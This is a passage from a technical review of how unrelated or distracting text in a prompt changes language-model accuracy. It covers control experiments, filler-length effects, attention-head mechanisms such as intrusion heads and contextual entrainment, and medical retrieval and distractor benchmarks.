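| grok-4.3 | 74.4 | 72.6 | 73.3 | 70.7 | 68.2 |

gpt-5-mini's accuracy was three to four points lower with similar documents than with random ones, and the difference is statistically significant when the two sizes are combined (p = 0.016). The other two models show no consistent difference. Length may account for part of the gap, since the prompts with similar documents were typically 6% to 11% longer.

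Four random documents made the prompt about three times as long, but accuracy fell by only 1.5 to 3.7 points. Luo and colleagues fairly describe gpt-5-mini's scores with random documents as staying near the baseline, but this doesn't show that the documents had no effect. Accuracy fell for all three models, and an experiment with 270 questions can reliably detect only differences of about five points or more if 10% of answers change between two arms.

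### Solutions to other problems

The mathematics experiment in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* is closer to a real control because the unrelated text replaced the relevant text. On 55 competition problems, Qwen3-4B's accuracy was 29.1% with the problem alone, 17.3% when the prompt also included four wrong solutions, and 12.7% when it included four solutions to other problems instead. This gives a direct measure of the presence effect, −16.4 points (95% interval −24.1 to −9.1).

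Accuracy fell from 29.1% to 17.3% with wrong solutions in the prompt. It was no higher (and not reliably lower) with solutions to other problems, so errors about the problem at hand weren't necessary for the fall. Without this off-topic arm, the obvious explanation would have been that the errors in the wrong solutions misled the model.

The model may have stopped working through the problem itself. It wrote about 8,300 tokens on average when it had only the problem, and about 1,700 when it also had the four wrong solutions. Those solutions lowered accuracy mainly on problems that the model could solve at least once in 24 attempts. On the harder ones, accuracy was already so low that it could hardly fall. Similarly, if a model nearly always fails without a source, unrelated text in a control can barely lower its accuracy, so a presence effect near zero doesn't show that the text is harmless.

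The prompts with four solutions were also very long, at around 18,700 tokens compared with about 200 for a problem alone. But when at least two of the four solutions were correct, the prompts were nearly as long and accuracy was 88.7%, compared with 59.7% for the same problems without solutions. Length therefore doesn't rule out high accuracy, though it might still have lowered accuracy by less than the correct answers raised it.

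### Length as a rival explanation

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to isolate the effect of length by putting up to 30,000 blank tokens between the facts of a problem and its question. GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on school mathematics, 1.0 on a general knowledge test and nothing on a simple addition task. Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on the school mathematics. A Claude model fell by 67.6 points on the general knowledge test, to 14.6%. Guessing would score about 25% on that four-option test, so the model had probably stopped giving valid answers. A huge gap in the middle of a prompt is also unusual input for a model, so these results may not reflect length alone.

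Du and colleagues also hid the added tokens from two smaller models, Llama 3 and Mistral, leaving only a gap in the numbering of token positions. Accuracy still fell by 7.9 to 50 points with 30,000 hidden tokens. They concluded that length itself lowers accuracy.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes this, at least for looking things up. In Liu's test, the model has to find one statement in a long text, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821." Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the right code at least 96% of the time with 32,000 tokens of neutral filler around the statement (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence). When Liu hid the same filler the way Du and colleagues had, accuracy fell to about 50%. The gap in the numbering therefore did more harm than the text, and the hidden-token experiments probably don't measure the effect of ordinary length.

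Accuracy did fall, to between 11% and 21%, when the filler was made of similar statements, some of which gave the river a different code. In shorter texts, similar statements about other things lowered accuracy very little by themselves, and nearly all the loss came from statements that contradicted the right one.

Liu also gave the same small model a general knowledge test with several kinds of filler, at a length of 4,096 tokens:

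| Filler | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1 |
| Neutral text | 57.5 |
| Neutral text, hidden from the model | 53.9 |
| Blank space | 36.0 |

At the same length, blanks lowered accuracy by 23 points and readable text lowered it by less than two. A researcher who used blanks to match the length of a clinical guideline could mistake 20 points of harm from the blanks for a benefit of the guideline. Readable text is a better control for length, but it can still lower accuracy on some tasks. Serval's irrelevant blocks caused a model to miscount a series of records, and keeping a running count is harder than finding a single statement.

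Length can also confuse research on few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains several worked examples. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (Ovcharov, 2026) measured how much the examples changed twelve models' internal state at the point of answering. Random text of the same length produced 11% to 79% of that change, according to the paper's results table (its summary gives 40% to 79%). The total change was a poor predictor of whether examples improved a model's accuracy. The change left after subtracting the effect of random text was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.65 across ten models, although leaving out one model lowers this to 0.50.

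This applies the same subtraction as the relevance effect to a model's internal state, so it doesn't show what random text did to accuracy. The closest evidence is a test in which Ovcharov left the examples in the prompt but stopped Llama 3.3 from attending to them. Accuracy was 59.3%, compared with 55.9% when the model could use the examples and 58.3% when there were none. Ovcharov takes the one-point gain over no examples as a sign that the extra length helped, but that gain is only two correct answers out of 204 questions.

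### Extra tokens that help

There is better evidence that meaningless text can raise accuracy. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) asked large models questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" and made them answer without writing out any steps. Between the question and the answer, they put a row of dots, a count ("1 2 3 4 5") or the letters of the alphabet. DeepSeek V3's accuracy on these questions rose from 54% to about 72%. On systems of equations, its accuracy rose from 31.1% to 61.0%, and Kimi K2's rose from 18.4% to 36.4%. The filler contains no information about the problem, so the benefit must come from the extra tokens themselves, which appear to let the model do more computation before answering.

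*Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) also mentions work from 2024 in which long meaningless sequences after a sentence improved results on some tasks. But the benefit isn't universal. A very large Qwen model gained a little on a letter puzzle and nothing on addition, and counts or alphabets helped DeepSeek V3 less when they were scrambled.

Position matters even more, since the filler didn't help at all when Brauer and colleagues put it before the question. Sources in a prompt usually come before the question too, so an unrelated source would probably not produce this kind of gain. In Song and colleagues' depression study, for example, GPT-4o had to give its grade at once, and filler can improve that sort of answer, but the vocal nodules list came before the text it had to grade. A researcher who moved the list to the end of the prompt might get a different presence effect from the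 same words.

### Reasoning models and newer models

Much of this evidence comes from models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The large losses from one irrelevant sentence were measured on two OpenAI models of the GPT-3 generation. The gains from random documents were measured on models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and Liu's lookup results on models with 3 billion or fewer. Levy and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion parameters, but those date from 2024. The filler results are the main exception, since they include Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. Brauer and colleagues also cite earlier work in which 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-step questions from 18% to 34%.

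Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, could behave differently. While reasoning, they can identify a text as off-topic and disregard it, and the chain of thought gives them extra tokens to compute with. Luo and colleagues ran gpt-5-mini and gemini-3.5-flash with a medium amount of reasoning, and random documents changed their accuracy by at most 2.2 points. Both are lighter models in their families, and none of the three models in the study is among the strongest available at the end of 2026.

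The other results on reasoning models are weaker evidence about ordinary use. Brauer and colleagues found that filler raised Kimi K2.5's accuracy on systems of equations from 31% to 46%, but they had switched off the model's reasoning. The mathematics study also included a version of Qwen3-4B trained to reason, but the model solved so many of the problems that the researchers could assemble four wrong solutions for only three of them. Three problems are too few to show whether reasoning protects a model from the text in its prompt.

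## How unrelated text reaches the answer inside a model

The same random passages can raise one model's accuracy and lower another's, and researchers can't tell why from accuracy scores alone. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, they can measure what each part of the model adds to an answer and switch parts off to see whether an unrelated sentence changed the answer by acting as evidence or in some other way.

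### Attention heads and logits

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, divides a prompt into tokens and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. Each layer in the model's stack adds to the numbers in these lists. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) developed the now common description of each list as a running total.

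Two kinds of component add to each token's list. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one token at a time and often adds associations, so the list for "Germany" comes to hold information about German cities and the German language. An attention head moves information between tokens. At each token, it divides its attention among that token and the earlier ones, in shares that add up to 1, and adds information from each in proportion to its share. In "The capital of Germany is", a head working at "is" might put 60% of its attention on "Germany" and add information that favours "Berlin". If an unrelated sentence comes first, any attention that goes to it leaves less for the other tokens.

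The model predicts the next token from the list at the last position. As *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out, this is the only position with access to the whole prompt. The model converts the list there into a score for every token in its vocabulary. This score is the token's logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

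P(Berlin) = e^(logit of "Berlin") / (sum of e^(logit) over all tokens)

Here is an invented example with a vocabulary of three words:

| | Logits: Berlin, Munich, computers | Probabilities (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 5, 3, 0 | 88, 12, 1 |
| "Berlin" falls by 1.1 | 3.9, 3, 0 | 70, 28, 1 |
| "Computers" rises by 4 | 5, 3, 4 | 67, 9, 24 |

"Berlin" can become less likely because its own logit fell or because another word's logit rose. If all three logits rise or fall by the same amount, the probabilities don't change. "Berlin" is still the most likely word in every row, so a model that always picks the most likely word would answer correctly each time.

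### Five classes of context

*The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) sorts the text that can precede a question into five classes. The table gives the paper's example of each class and the change it caused in the logit of "Berlin". The last column gives the nearest kind of source in a control experiment.

| Class | Text before "The capital of Germany is" | Change in logit of "Berlin" | Nearest kind of source |
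|---|---|---|---|
| Golden | "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 | Relevant source |
| Counterfactual | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 | Altered source |
| Related | "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 | Near-miss source |
| Irrelevant | "Computers are useful." | −1.1 | Unrelated source |
| Random | "Calculator." | −0.2 | Random words |

A fall of 1.1 in the logit of "Berlin" cuts its odds against any word with an unchanged logit to about a third of their previous value. A longer sentence about computers lowered the logit by 2.3. The sentence about France doesn't contain the answer but still raised the logit, presumably because it shows that the next word should be a capital city.

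The vocal nodules list that Song and colleagues gave to their grader model fits best in the irrelevant class. Hoarseness and a dry throat are no evidence about whether an explanation of depression is good. But the list also resembles the sentence about France, because it gives the signs of a condition, though the wrong one. It could conceivably have shown GPT-4o what kind of detail to look for in an explanation. The anxiety criteria belong more clearly in the related class.

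The comparison is also imperfect because Kukreja and colleagues' prompts didn't include an instruction to use the stray sentence, while the depression study's rubric included an instruction for GPT-4o to use its checklist.

### How "Berlin" loses support

Kukreja and colleagues measured how strongly the MLPs at the subject of a question favoured words associated with that subject over words associated with another one. Adding an unrelated sentence left this preference effectively unchanged, which suggests that the sentence about computers doesn't disrupt what the model represents about Germany. The MLPs also added associations at the unrelated words, so they process "Computers" in the same way as "Germany".

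Some attention heads then copy words from the unrelated sentence to the last position. When the researchers replaced the information at one earlier word with that of a different word, while holding the heads' attention fixed, the heads' output shifted towards the new word. This copying doesn't need a repeated pattern. Many models have heads that repeat an earlier sequence, making "B" more likely after "A B … A". When the researchers removed the earlier "A", the copying heads kept 7% to 26% of their contribution to "B", while heads chosen for pattern-matching kept almost none.

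Other heads, in the middle layers, attend strongly to the answer when the prompt contains it. They gave 19% to 27% of their attention to a correct answer in a matching sentence and about 1% to unrelated filler. The filler still made the model's answer worse, because avoiding it at this stage doesn't undo what earlier components have added.

The most direct evidence on the loss concerns attention heads that the researchers call intrusion heads. They scored each head by multiplying the share of its attention that went to the unrelated text by the drop in its direct contribution to the right answer, compared with the question alone. A head that gave 30% of its attention to the unrelated text and contributed 0.5 less to the right answer would score 0.15 on that prompt. A head's final score is its average over many prompts.

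The pattern is clearest in GPT-2 XL, the oldest of the five models tested. In a set of twenty high-scoring heads, a quarter of the attention moved to the unrelated text. The heads' combined contribution to the unrelated words rose by 7.08, mostly through information taken directly from those words. Their contribution to the right answer fell by 2.95, but only 0.04 of that came directly from the unrelated text. The rest came from weaker contributions from other positions, mainly the question. So when the sentence about computers is present, the heads pass on less of the question's support for "Berlin".

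In Llama-3.1-8B the corresponding fall was only 0.06, so these heads probably explain much less there. Kukreja and colleagues also reset the outputs of the twenty top-scoring heads to their values without the unrelated text. After a short unrelated text, this recovered 93% of the drop in the right answer's logit in GPT-2 XL, but only 24% in Llama and 18% in Mistral. Resetting randomly chosen heads recovered less than 5% in each model. The top-scoring heads are clearly involved, but most of the drop in Llama and Mistral must come from elsewhere.

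The size of the loss also depends on how one measures it. Averaged over many factual questions, the changes were:

| Model | Short text: right answer's logit | Short text: lead over best rival | Long text: right answer's logit | Long text: lead over best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.45 | −0.28 | −1.88 | −1.20 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.71 | −0.11 | −1.57 | −0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.52 | +0.33 | −0.48 | −0.79 |
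| Pythia-6.9B | −0.53 | −0.53 | −1.23 | −0.90 |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.38 | −0.32 | −1.72 | −1.26 |

In Llama, a short unrelated text lowered the right answer's logit by 1.45, but the strongest wrong answer's logit fell by nearly as much, so the right answer's lead shrank by only 0.28. The fall of 1.1 for "Berlin" may overstate the risk of a wrong answer in the same way. In Qwen, a short unrelated text strengthened the right answer. A paragraph of about 100 tokens reduced the lead in all five models.

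### Masking ten heads

If intrusion heads do harm by attending to unrelated text, blocking that attention should help. Kukreja and colleagues chose about ten heads in each model, roughly 1% of the total, leaving out those the model relies on most to find answers in its context. They then blocked these heads' attention from the last position to the context. If a head had been giving 20% of its attention to that text, the remaining words' share rises from 80% to 100%, so their contributions grow by a quarter (1 ÷ 0.8).

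The researchers chose the heads once, on factual questions, and tested the mask on four other tasks. The table shows how much of the accuracy lost to added text each method recovered:

| Task | Added text | Mask (%) | Oracle (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC | Irrelevant quantities in arithmetic problems | 57.3 | 96.7 |
| GSM-IC | One irrelevant sentence in an arithmetic problem | 58.5 | 108.8 |
| HotpotQA | Wikipedia paragraphs that don't support the answer | 48.5 | 85.5 |
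| PubMedQA | Irrelevant medical abstracts | 63.3 | 99.3 |
| Mean | | 56.9 | 97.6 |

On GSM-IC, for example, Llama solved 64% of the original problems, 47% with an irrelevant sentence added, and 59% with both the sentence and the mask. The mask recovered 12 of the 17 percentage points lost.

The average of 57% is probably a little high. An appendix compares the methods only on settings that have results for all of them. On those settings, the mask recovered 45% on PubMedQA, which would lower the average to about 52%. Recovery also isn't meaningful where the added text did no harm, so the average excludes those settings. In one of them, a single irrelevant abstract raised Pythia's accuracy from 62% to 66%, and the mask lowered it to 57%.

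On the factual questions, a ten-head mask in Llama raised the right answer's logit by only 0.009 with short unrelated text and 0.015 with long unrelated text, a tiny fraction of the losses in the earlier table. The mask evidently helps on longer tasks, but these results don't explain why it helps so much.

The oracle in the last column is a much larger intervention. The researchers ran the model on the input without the added text and saved the whole list of numbers at the last position in a late layer. They then used it to replace the corresponding list in the run with the added text, and repeated this for every token of the answer. This isn't a practical repair, because it requires knowing which text is irrelevant, and anyone who knew that could take the answer directly from the run without it.

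The 97.6% is also less surprising given that the replacement in Llama went in at layer 30 of 32. Nearly all the computation was over by then, so the model was mostly finishing an answer that the clean run had already worked out. Still, the result shows that the added text harmed the answer through the state at the last position, and that the final layers could produce a good answer from a clean state. On GSM-IC, the repaired runs did slightly better than the clean ones, and Kukreja and colleagues offer only a tentative explanation.

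### Contextual entrainment

Unrelated text can also change a model's output by making its own words more likely. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, call this contextual entrainment. A model gives a higher logit to any token that has already appeared in the prompt, even if it is unrelated to the question. They tested GPT-2 XL and four Llama models on simple factual questions. In one prompt, putting the word "Promotion" before a question about the colour of a mango's inside made "Promotion" a more likely answer, even though it is nonsensical.

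Words from the added text often became 10 to 100 times more likely, but most started with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. On questions about capital cities, the misleading word from a statement about another country rose on average from about 1,757th to 38th place in Llama-3.1-8B's ranking, while the right answer stayed first. Entrainment can change the logits a lot without changing the accuracy score. It matters more when the model is nearly undecided.

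Niu and colleagues also found that unrelated text slightly lowered the right answer's logit, except in the one instruction-tuned model (a model trained further to follow instructions). Related text sometimes helped. For example, Llama-3.1-8B continued "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words such as "love" and "football", but favoured "Spanish" after a sentence about Russian.

For each kind of fact, the researchers searched for heads whose removal would reduce entrainment, and identified 3% to 11% of the model's heads. Switching off 36 heads identified for capital cities moved the misleading word back down to about 1,290th place. The sets differed between kinds of fact, but Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, found many of the same heads across such searches, so at least part of the mechanism is general.

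None of the 36 entrainment heads is among Llama's top twenty intrusion heads. Kukreja and colleagues take this as a sign that the two groups differ, but two random sets of those sizes would share only 0.7 heads on average, so an overlap of zero is weak evidence. The heads' positions are better evidence, because 17 of the 20 intrusion heads are in the last third of the network, compared with 3 of the 36 entrainment heads.

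### Larger and instruction-tuned models

The main experiments in *The Intrusion Pathway* used base models with up to about 8 billion parameters, which have learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. The researchers traced the pathway on short prompts, mostly simple facts, and on sentences where the model had to work out which of two people received something. They also tested the oracle, but not the mask, on models with up to 72 billion parameters, and it worked there too. The models people use for clinical work are usually much larger and instruction-tuned. They are also often closed, which prevents outside researchers from inspecting their attention heads.

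The effect of model size seems to depend on the kind of copying. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models resisted misinformation better but were worse at ignoring noise. In base models from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, the boost to a false answer's logit fell from 9.69 to 2.30 with size, while the boost to a random word's logit rose from 0.82 to 1.97. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) found that, in models of up to 72 billion parameters, the tendency to repeat whole sentences generally weakened with size but did not disappear.

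Instruction tuning may make a model less sensitive to unrelated text. In Liu and Chu's experiments, adding a true statement about something else, such as "Paris is in France" before a question about Tokyo, cut the accuracy of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B from 79.4% to 44.7%. The instruction-tuned version fell only from 79.2% to 73.0%. Results from base models could therefore greatly exaggerate how much a stray sentence would affect a chatbot's answers.

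### What a changed answer means for the control

An unrelated source can change a model's output even if the model doesn't treat it as evidence. Attention heads may copy words from the source or pass on less information from the question, and neither requires the text to support any particular answer. If GPT-4o gives an explanation a 4 with one checklist and a 6 with another, the change alone doesn't show that it applied either checklist.

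For the "Berlin" logits, the presence effect is −1.1 and the relevance effect is 4.8 − (−1.1) = 5.9. The right text therefore appears to help by 5.9, but 1.1 of that comes from the control text lowering the logit.

Entrainment also complicates tests with an altered source. If a model answers "Munich" after reading that Munich is Germany's capital, it may have accepted the claim, or the word may have become more likely just because it appeared in the prompt. Mentioning Munich in both versions of the source, but as the capital in only one, would help separate these explanations. Changing the required duration of depressive symptoms is a safer test when the answer is yes or no, because the change introduces neither word.

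Much the same applies to numerical grades. The vocal nodules list contains no numbers, so copying from it couldn't directly favour a particular score. The anxiety list mentions "6 months" and the "schizophrenia" list "1 month", which might make a grader slightly more likely to give a 6 or a 1. The effect is probably small, since the rubric already contains both numbers in every arm, but researchers could rule it out by writing the durations as words.

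## Unrelated documents in medical question answering

Studies of medical RAG usually compare a model given retrieved passages with the same model without them, and they rarely include an arm with unrelated documents. When medical researchers do use irrelevant text, they more often use it to stress-test a model than as a control.

### Small gains from retrieval

In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) tested five open models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on questions from ten medical datasets, with and without retrieval. Each of four search methods picked five documents from one of four collections: PubMed abstracts, medical textbooks, Yahoo Answers (a general question-and-answer site) and HealthCareMagic (a site where doctors answer patients). Gains from retrieval were usually within one or two points.

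On multiple-choice exam questions, retrieval lowered average accuracy in 18 of the 20 pairings of a model with a collection, and the best pairing raised it by only half a point. Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 75.7% to between 68.6% and 72.3%. On written answers, scored by ROUGE-L, the largest average gain was 1.2 points. The exception was BioASQ, a set of 80 questions whose reference answers are based on PubMed articles. PubMed abstracts raised Llama-3.1-70B's score on that set from 21.9 to 29.0.

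The four collections also provide a rough test of whether relevance matters. Posts on Yahoo Answers should be much poorer sources for a medical exam than PubMed abstracts, but two of the five models did better on the multiple-choice questions with Yahoo Answers, and the other three did at most one point worse. The content of the documents may have made little difference. But the search still returned the posts that best matched each question, so Yahoo Answers isn't an unrelated source.

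Nourbakhsh and colleagues suggest that the main bottleneck is the models' limited ability to use evidence, but they acknowledge that they did not measure evidence use directly. The models' parametric knowledge could also explain much of the pattern. Llama-3.1-70B answered 86.4% of the exam questions correctly without any documents, so even a model that read every passage carefully would have had little room to improve.

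### Twenty added documents

In a smaller test, the same researchers used PubMedQA, a set of questions about research findings with the answers yes, no or maybe. They chose 100 questions for which a grader model judged that all four search methods had found enough information to answer. Then they mixed 20 unrelated documents in with the relevant ones. The table gives the proportion of correct answers with BM25, a search method that looks for documents containing the question's words:

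| Model | No retrieval | Relevant documents | Relevant documents plus 20 unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

Llama-3.1-70B answered 25 more questions in 100 correctly when given the relevant documents, but then adding unrelated ones reduced its correct answers by 40 in 100. Both changes are too large to be explained by chance, whichever answers changed. The two Qwen models did not improve with the relevant documents under any search method. With the unrelated documents mixed in, every model scored between 0.23 and 0.35 with every search method.

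Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that even small amounts of distracting text can sharply reduce accuracy, but the 20 unrelated documents they added are not a small amount. If the search supplied five documents, as in their main experiments, the unrelated ones made up four fifths of the source.

The extra documents also made the prompt much longer, and the test has no comparison with other text of the same length. Another experiment in the study gives a rough idea of how much length mattered, although it used different questions. The researchers varied the number of retrieved PubMed abstracts from 1 to 50 on multiple-choice questions. Llama-3.1-70B did best with 25 or more, so it could evidently handle prompts of that length. Mistral-7B got steadily worse after three abstracts and fell to about 51%, so length could explain more of its drop on PubMedQA.

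Random guessing also can't explain the low scores. A model that chose at random among yes, no and maybe would be right about a third of the time. Llama-3.1-70B's 26 correct answers out of 100 could be bad luck on their own, since guessing would do that badly about 7% of the time. But the test produced 20 scores, one for each pairing of a model with a search method. Seventeen are below a third, and the average of all 20 is 28%. Guessing would almost never average that low over 2,000 answers.

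The models may have shifted towards one answer. In PubMedQA's full expert-labelled set, about 55% of the answers are yes, 34% no and 11% maybe. If the 100 questions have a similar mix, a model that always answered "maybe" would score about 0.11. "Maybe" would also be an understandable answer when most of the documents are unrelated to the question. Always answering "yes" would score about 0.55, which is higher than any of the five models scored without retrieval. Some of the gain from relevant documents could therefore have come from a shift towards "yes".

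Format failures are another possibility. The study prompted models for "clinically detailed responses" to expert questions, did not list the three permitted answers in its templates, and limited responses to 300 tokens. A model that used those tokens to discuss the documents might not have given an answer. Mazuryk and colleagues found that a token limit cut off many of Llama 3's wrong answers when the prompt included random passages. Counting the yes, no, maybe and unreadable answers in each arm would probably show whether this happened.

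Even with those counts, the test could not measure a presence effect or a relevance effect, because no arm replaced the relevant documents with unrelated ones.

### Expert judgments of retrieved passages

In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) looked at each step of the process in more detail. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B each answered 200 questions with and without 16 retrieved passages. Half the questions came from patients and half were in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Eighteen medical experts made 80,502 annotations of the answers.

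The experts counted a passage as relevant if it supported at least one statement that a good answer must contain. Only 22% of the passages met this standard, and for 31% of the questions none did. The standard is strict, since even a passage about the right disease counts as irrelevant if it supports none of the essential statements. Many of the "irrelevant" passages are therefore closer to near-miss sources than to unrelated ones. A few were completely off-topic. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned text about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama described the character in its answer.

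Kim and colleagues write in their introduction that the models used irrelevant passages nearly twice as often as relevant ones, but their counts give a smaller ratio. GPT-4o cited 2.6 irrelevant and 1.8 relevant passages per question, and Llama cited 1.6 and 1.2. The models also had far more irrelevant passages to choose from. If GPT-4o had cited passages at random, about 22% of its citations would have been relevant. The actual figure was 41%, so it was selecting relevant passages to some extent, though not very well.

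Statements that cited irrelevant passages were correct less often than statements that cited relevant ones (85.5% versus 93.8% for Llama, and 95.2% versus 97.1% for GPT-4o). These comparisons are observational, because the researchers did not decide which passages a model cited, so the irrelevant passages may not have caused the errors. On a hard question, for example, the search may find nothing useful and the model may also be more likely to make a mistake.

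The comparison with and without retrieval is an experiment, because each model answered the same questions both ways. With retrieval, the share of answers free of factual errors fell from 68% to 62% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama. GPT-4o's net loss was 12 answers out of 200, which would be statistically significant by McNemar's test only if about 30 answers or fewer had changed in either direction.

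The experts' relevance labels also allow an estimate of something close to a presence effect. For about two thirds of the essential statements, none of the 16 passages gave any support, so the retrieved text was in effect the wrong source for those statements. Llama's answers covered 51.3% of them without retrieval and 44.8% with it. For GPT-4o, coverage fell from 64.2% to 62.1%. The wrong text seems to have led Llama to leave out things it would otherwise have included. This evidence is stronger than the comparison of cited passages, because the search results did not depend on what the model wrote.

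Kim and colleagues then tested two remedies on five sets of exam questions. A filter, which they trained on the experts' labels, removed passages that it judged irrelevant. For query rewriting, the model wrote a first answer, and the system used that answer as a new search query. The table gives Llama's accuracy in percent, with a search for 16 passages:

| Questions | No retrieval | Ordinary retrieval | With filter | With rewriting | With both |
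|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.2 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 73.4 | 76.2 |
| MMLU | 73.8 | 76.4 | 75.8 | 79.2 | 78.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.0 | 58.3 | 58.3 | 62.8 | 62.8 |
| MedMCQA | 52.8 | 57.8 | 63.6 | 60.4 | 62.2 |
| MedXpertQA | 13.6 | 16.2 | 18.4 | 17.6 | 20.6 |

The study's headline result is a 12-point gain over no retrieval for Llama on MedMCQA, with 32 passages and both remedies. Ordinary retrieval with 32 passages alone raised accuracy from 52.8% to 62.0%, so the remedies added only 2.8 points. They helped much more on MedQA, where ordinary retrieval had lowered accuracy slightly and the remedies raised it by about 10 points. For GPT-4o, retrieval with both remedies improved on no retrieval by up to 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 on MedXpertQA, but it did not help on the three easier sets.

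The filter's gains might not come only from removing irrelevant passages. Filtering also shortens the prompt, which might help no matter which passages are removed. Deleting the same number of passages at random would separate the two effects.

### Replacing the evidence

*MedAgent-R1* (2026) includes a replacement control in medical reasoning. The model retrieves evidence as it works, and the researchers trained it with rewards for using that evidence faithfully as well as for answering correctly. It scored 75.12 with the evidence it had retrieved, 58.50 when the researchers replaced that evidence with irrelevant content, and 54.63 with no evidence. The presence effect is about 3.9 points and the relevance effect 16.6, so most of the gain came from the content of the evidence.

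The researchers ran the same replacement on two other versions of the model. The version trained on worked examples lost 8.39 points, while the version rewarded only for correct answers lost 5.18. The researchers take the smaller loss as a sign that the second version retrieved evidence but made little use of it. The relevance effect therefore depends on a model's training as well as on the source.

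A larger relevance effect doesn't necessarily mean a better model. A model that relies heavily on its source loses more accuracy when given the wrong source, and some of that loss may be on questions it could have answered from memory.

Retrieval can help much more when a model can't answer from what it learned in training. *When Cases Get Rare* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 639 questions based on published reports of unusual cases, mostly about what a doctor should do once the standard options have failed. GPT-5.2 answered 56% correctly on its own and up to about 82% with case reports retrieved from a collection of 53,617. The collection included the reports the questions were based on, so this result is close to a best case for retrieval.

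The experiment did not test case reports about other patients. Such reports might have helped a little by showing the model what kind of answer to give. When the researchers supplied the correct report directly, more than 40% of the remaining errors by GPT-5.2 and three other leading models came from doing a different task from the one asked, such as recommending several steps instead of one. Still, the content of the reports probably accounts for much of the gain of about 26 points on rare cases. GPT-5.2 also wrote the questions and judged the answers, although doctors agreed with 93% of a sample of its judgments.

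### Distracting sentences in a patient's history

Medical distractor benchmarks put the irrelevant text in the description of the patient and leave the source unchanged. In *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) added to each exam question a sentence that used a medical term figuratively or applied it to someone other than the patient. In one question, a man arrives at hospital drowsy and smelling of alcohol, and GPT-4o diagnosed low blood sugar when the added sentence had his aunt mention a friend who carries candy for that condition.

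Accuracy fell by between 1.3% and 17.9%, depending on the model and the type of sentence. Open general-purpose models lost nearly 11% on average and commercial ones less than 4%. Reasoning models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were among the least affected.

The same study gave the models relevant excerpts from *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*, a standard textbook. The effect on accuracy ranged from a 10.3% loss to a 1.9% gain, and Vishwanath and colleagues conclude that retrieval itself can be a distraction. The losses alone don't show whether the harm came from the content of the excerpts or from having extra text in the prompt. Accuracy did not depend significantly on how closely an excerpt matched the question, which suggests that the content may not have been responsible. If it had been, closer matches might have had a different effect from looser ones. Excerpts on unrelated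 diseases would have tested this more directly.

Hong, Son and colleagues (2026), in *EXCISE*, made the distracting sentences harder to ignore. For each question, a model wrote up to eight sentences per type to suggest each wrong answer, and the researchers kept the one that most strongly misled a reference model. In one example the correct answer is "smudge cells", and the added sentence mentions a parrot with teardrop-shaped feathers, which points to "teardrop cells". Nine open models lost 19 to 32 points on these questions, compared with 7 to 13 on the benchmark from Vishwanath and colleagues:

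| Model | Original questions (%) | Earlier distractors (%) | Targeted distractors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.7 | 54.5 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.4 | 50.3 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 77.5 | 70.0 | 57.0 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 70.9 | 63.4 | 50.7 |
| MedGemma-27B | 73.3 | 65.2 | 51.9 |

The extra losses came from carefully chosen sentences, so they don't indicate how ordinary notes would affect accuracy. Telling three of the models to ignore irrelevant information changed their accuracy by half a point or less. In the parrot example, Llama's reasoning described the parrot as a red herring but still used it as a clue.

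Hong and colleagues also compared added sentences that pointed to a wrong answer with ones that pointed to the correct answer. Across four models, average accuracy was 40.8% with the misleading sentences and 78.5% with the helpful ones. When the researchers blocked the models' attention to the added sentence, accuracy was about 65% in both cases. So a sentence with no bearing on the patient could raise or lower accuracy, depending on which answer its words suggested. In a multiple-choice experiment, researchers should therefore check an unrelated source for the wording of every answer option, not just for facts about the case.

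In the same test, switching off attention heads that earlier studies had linked to distraction raised accuracy with the misleading sentences to 58.8%, but cut accuracy with the helpful sentences from 78.5% to 32.9%. The models had started avoiding whatever answer the sentence suggested, instead of ignoring the sentence.

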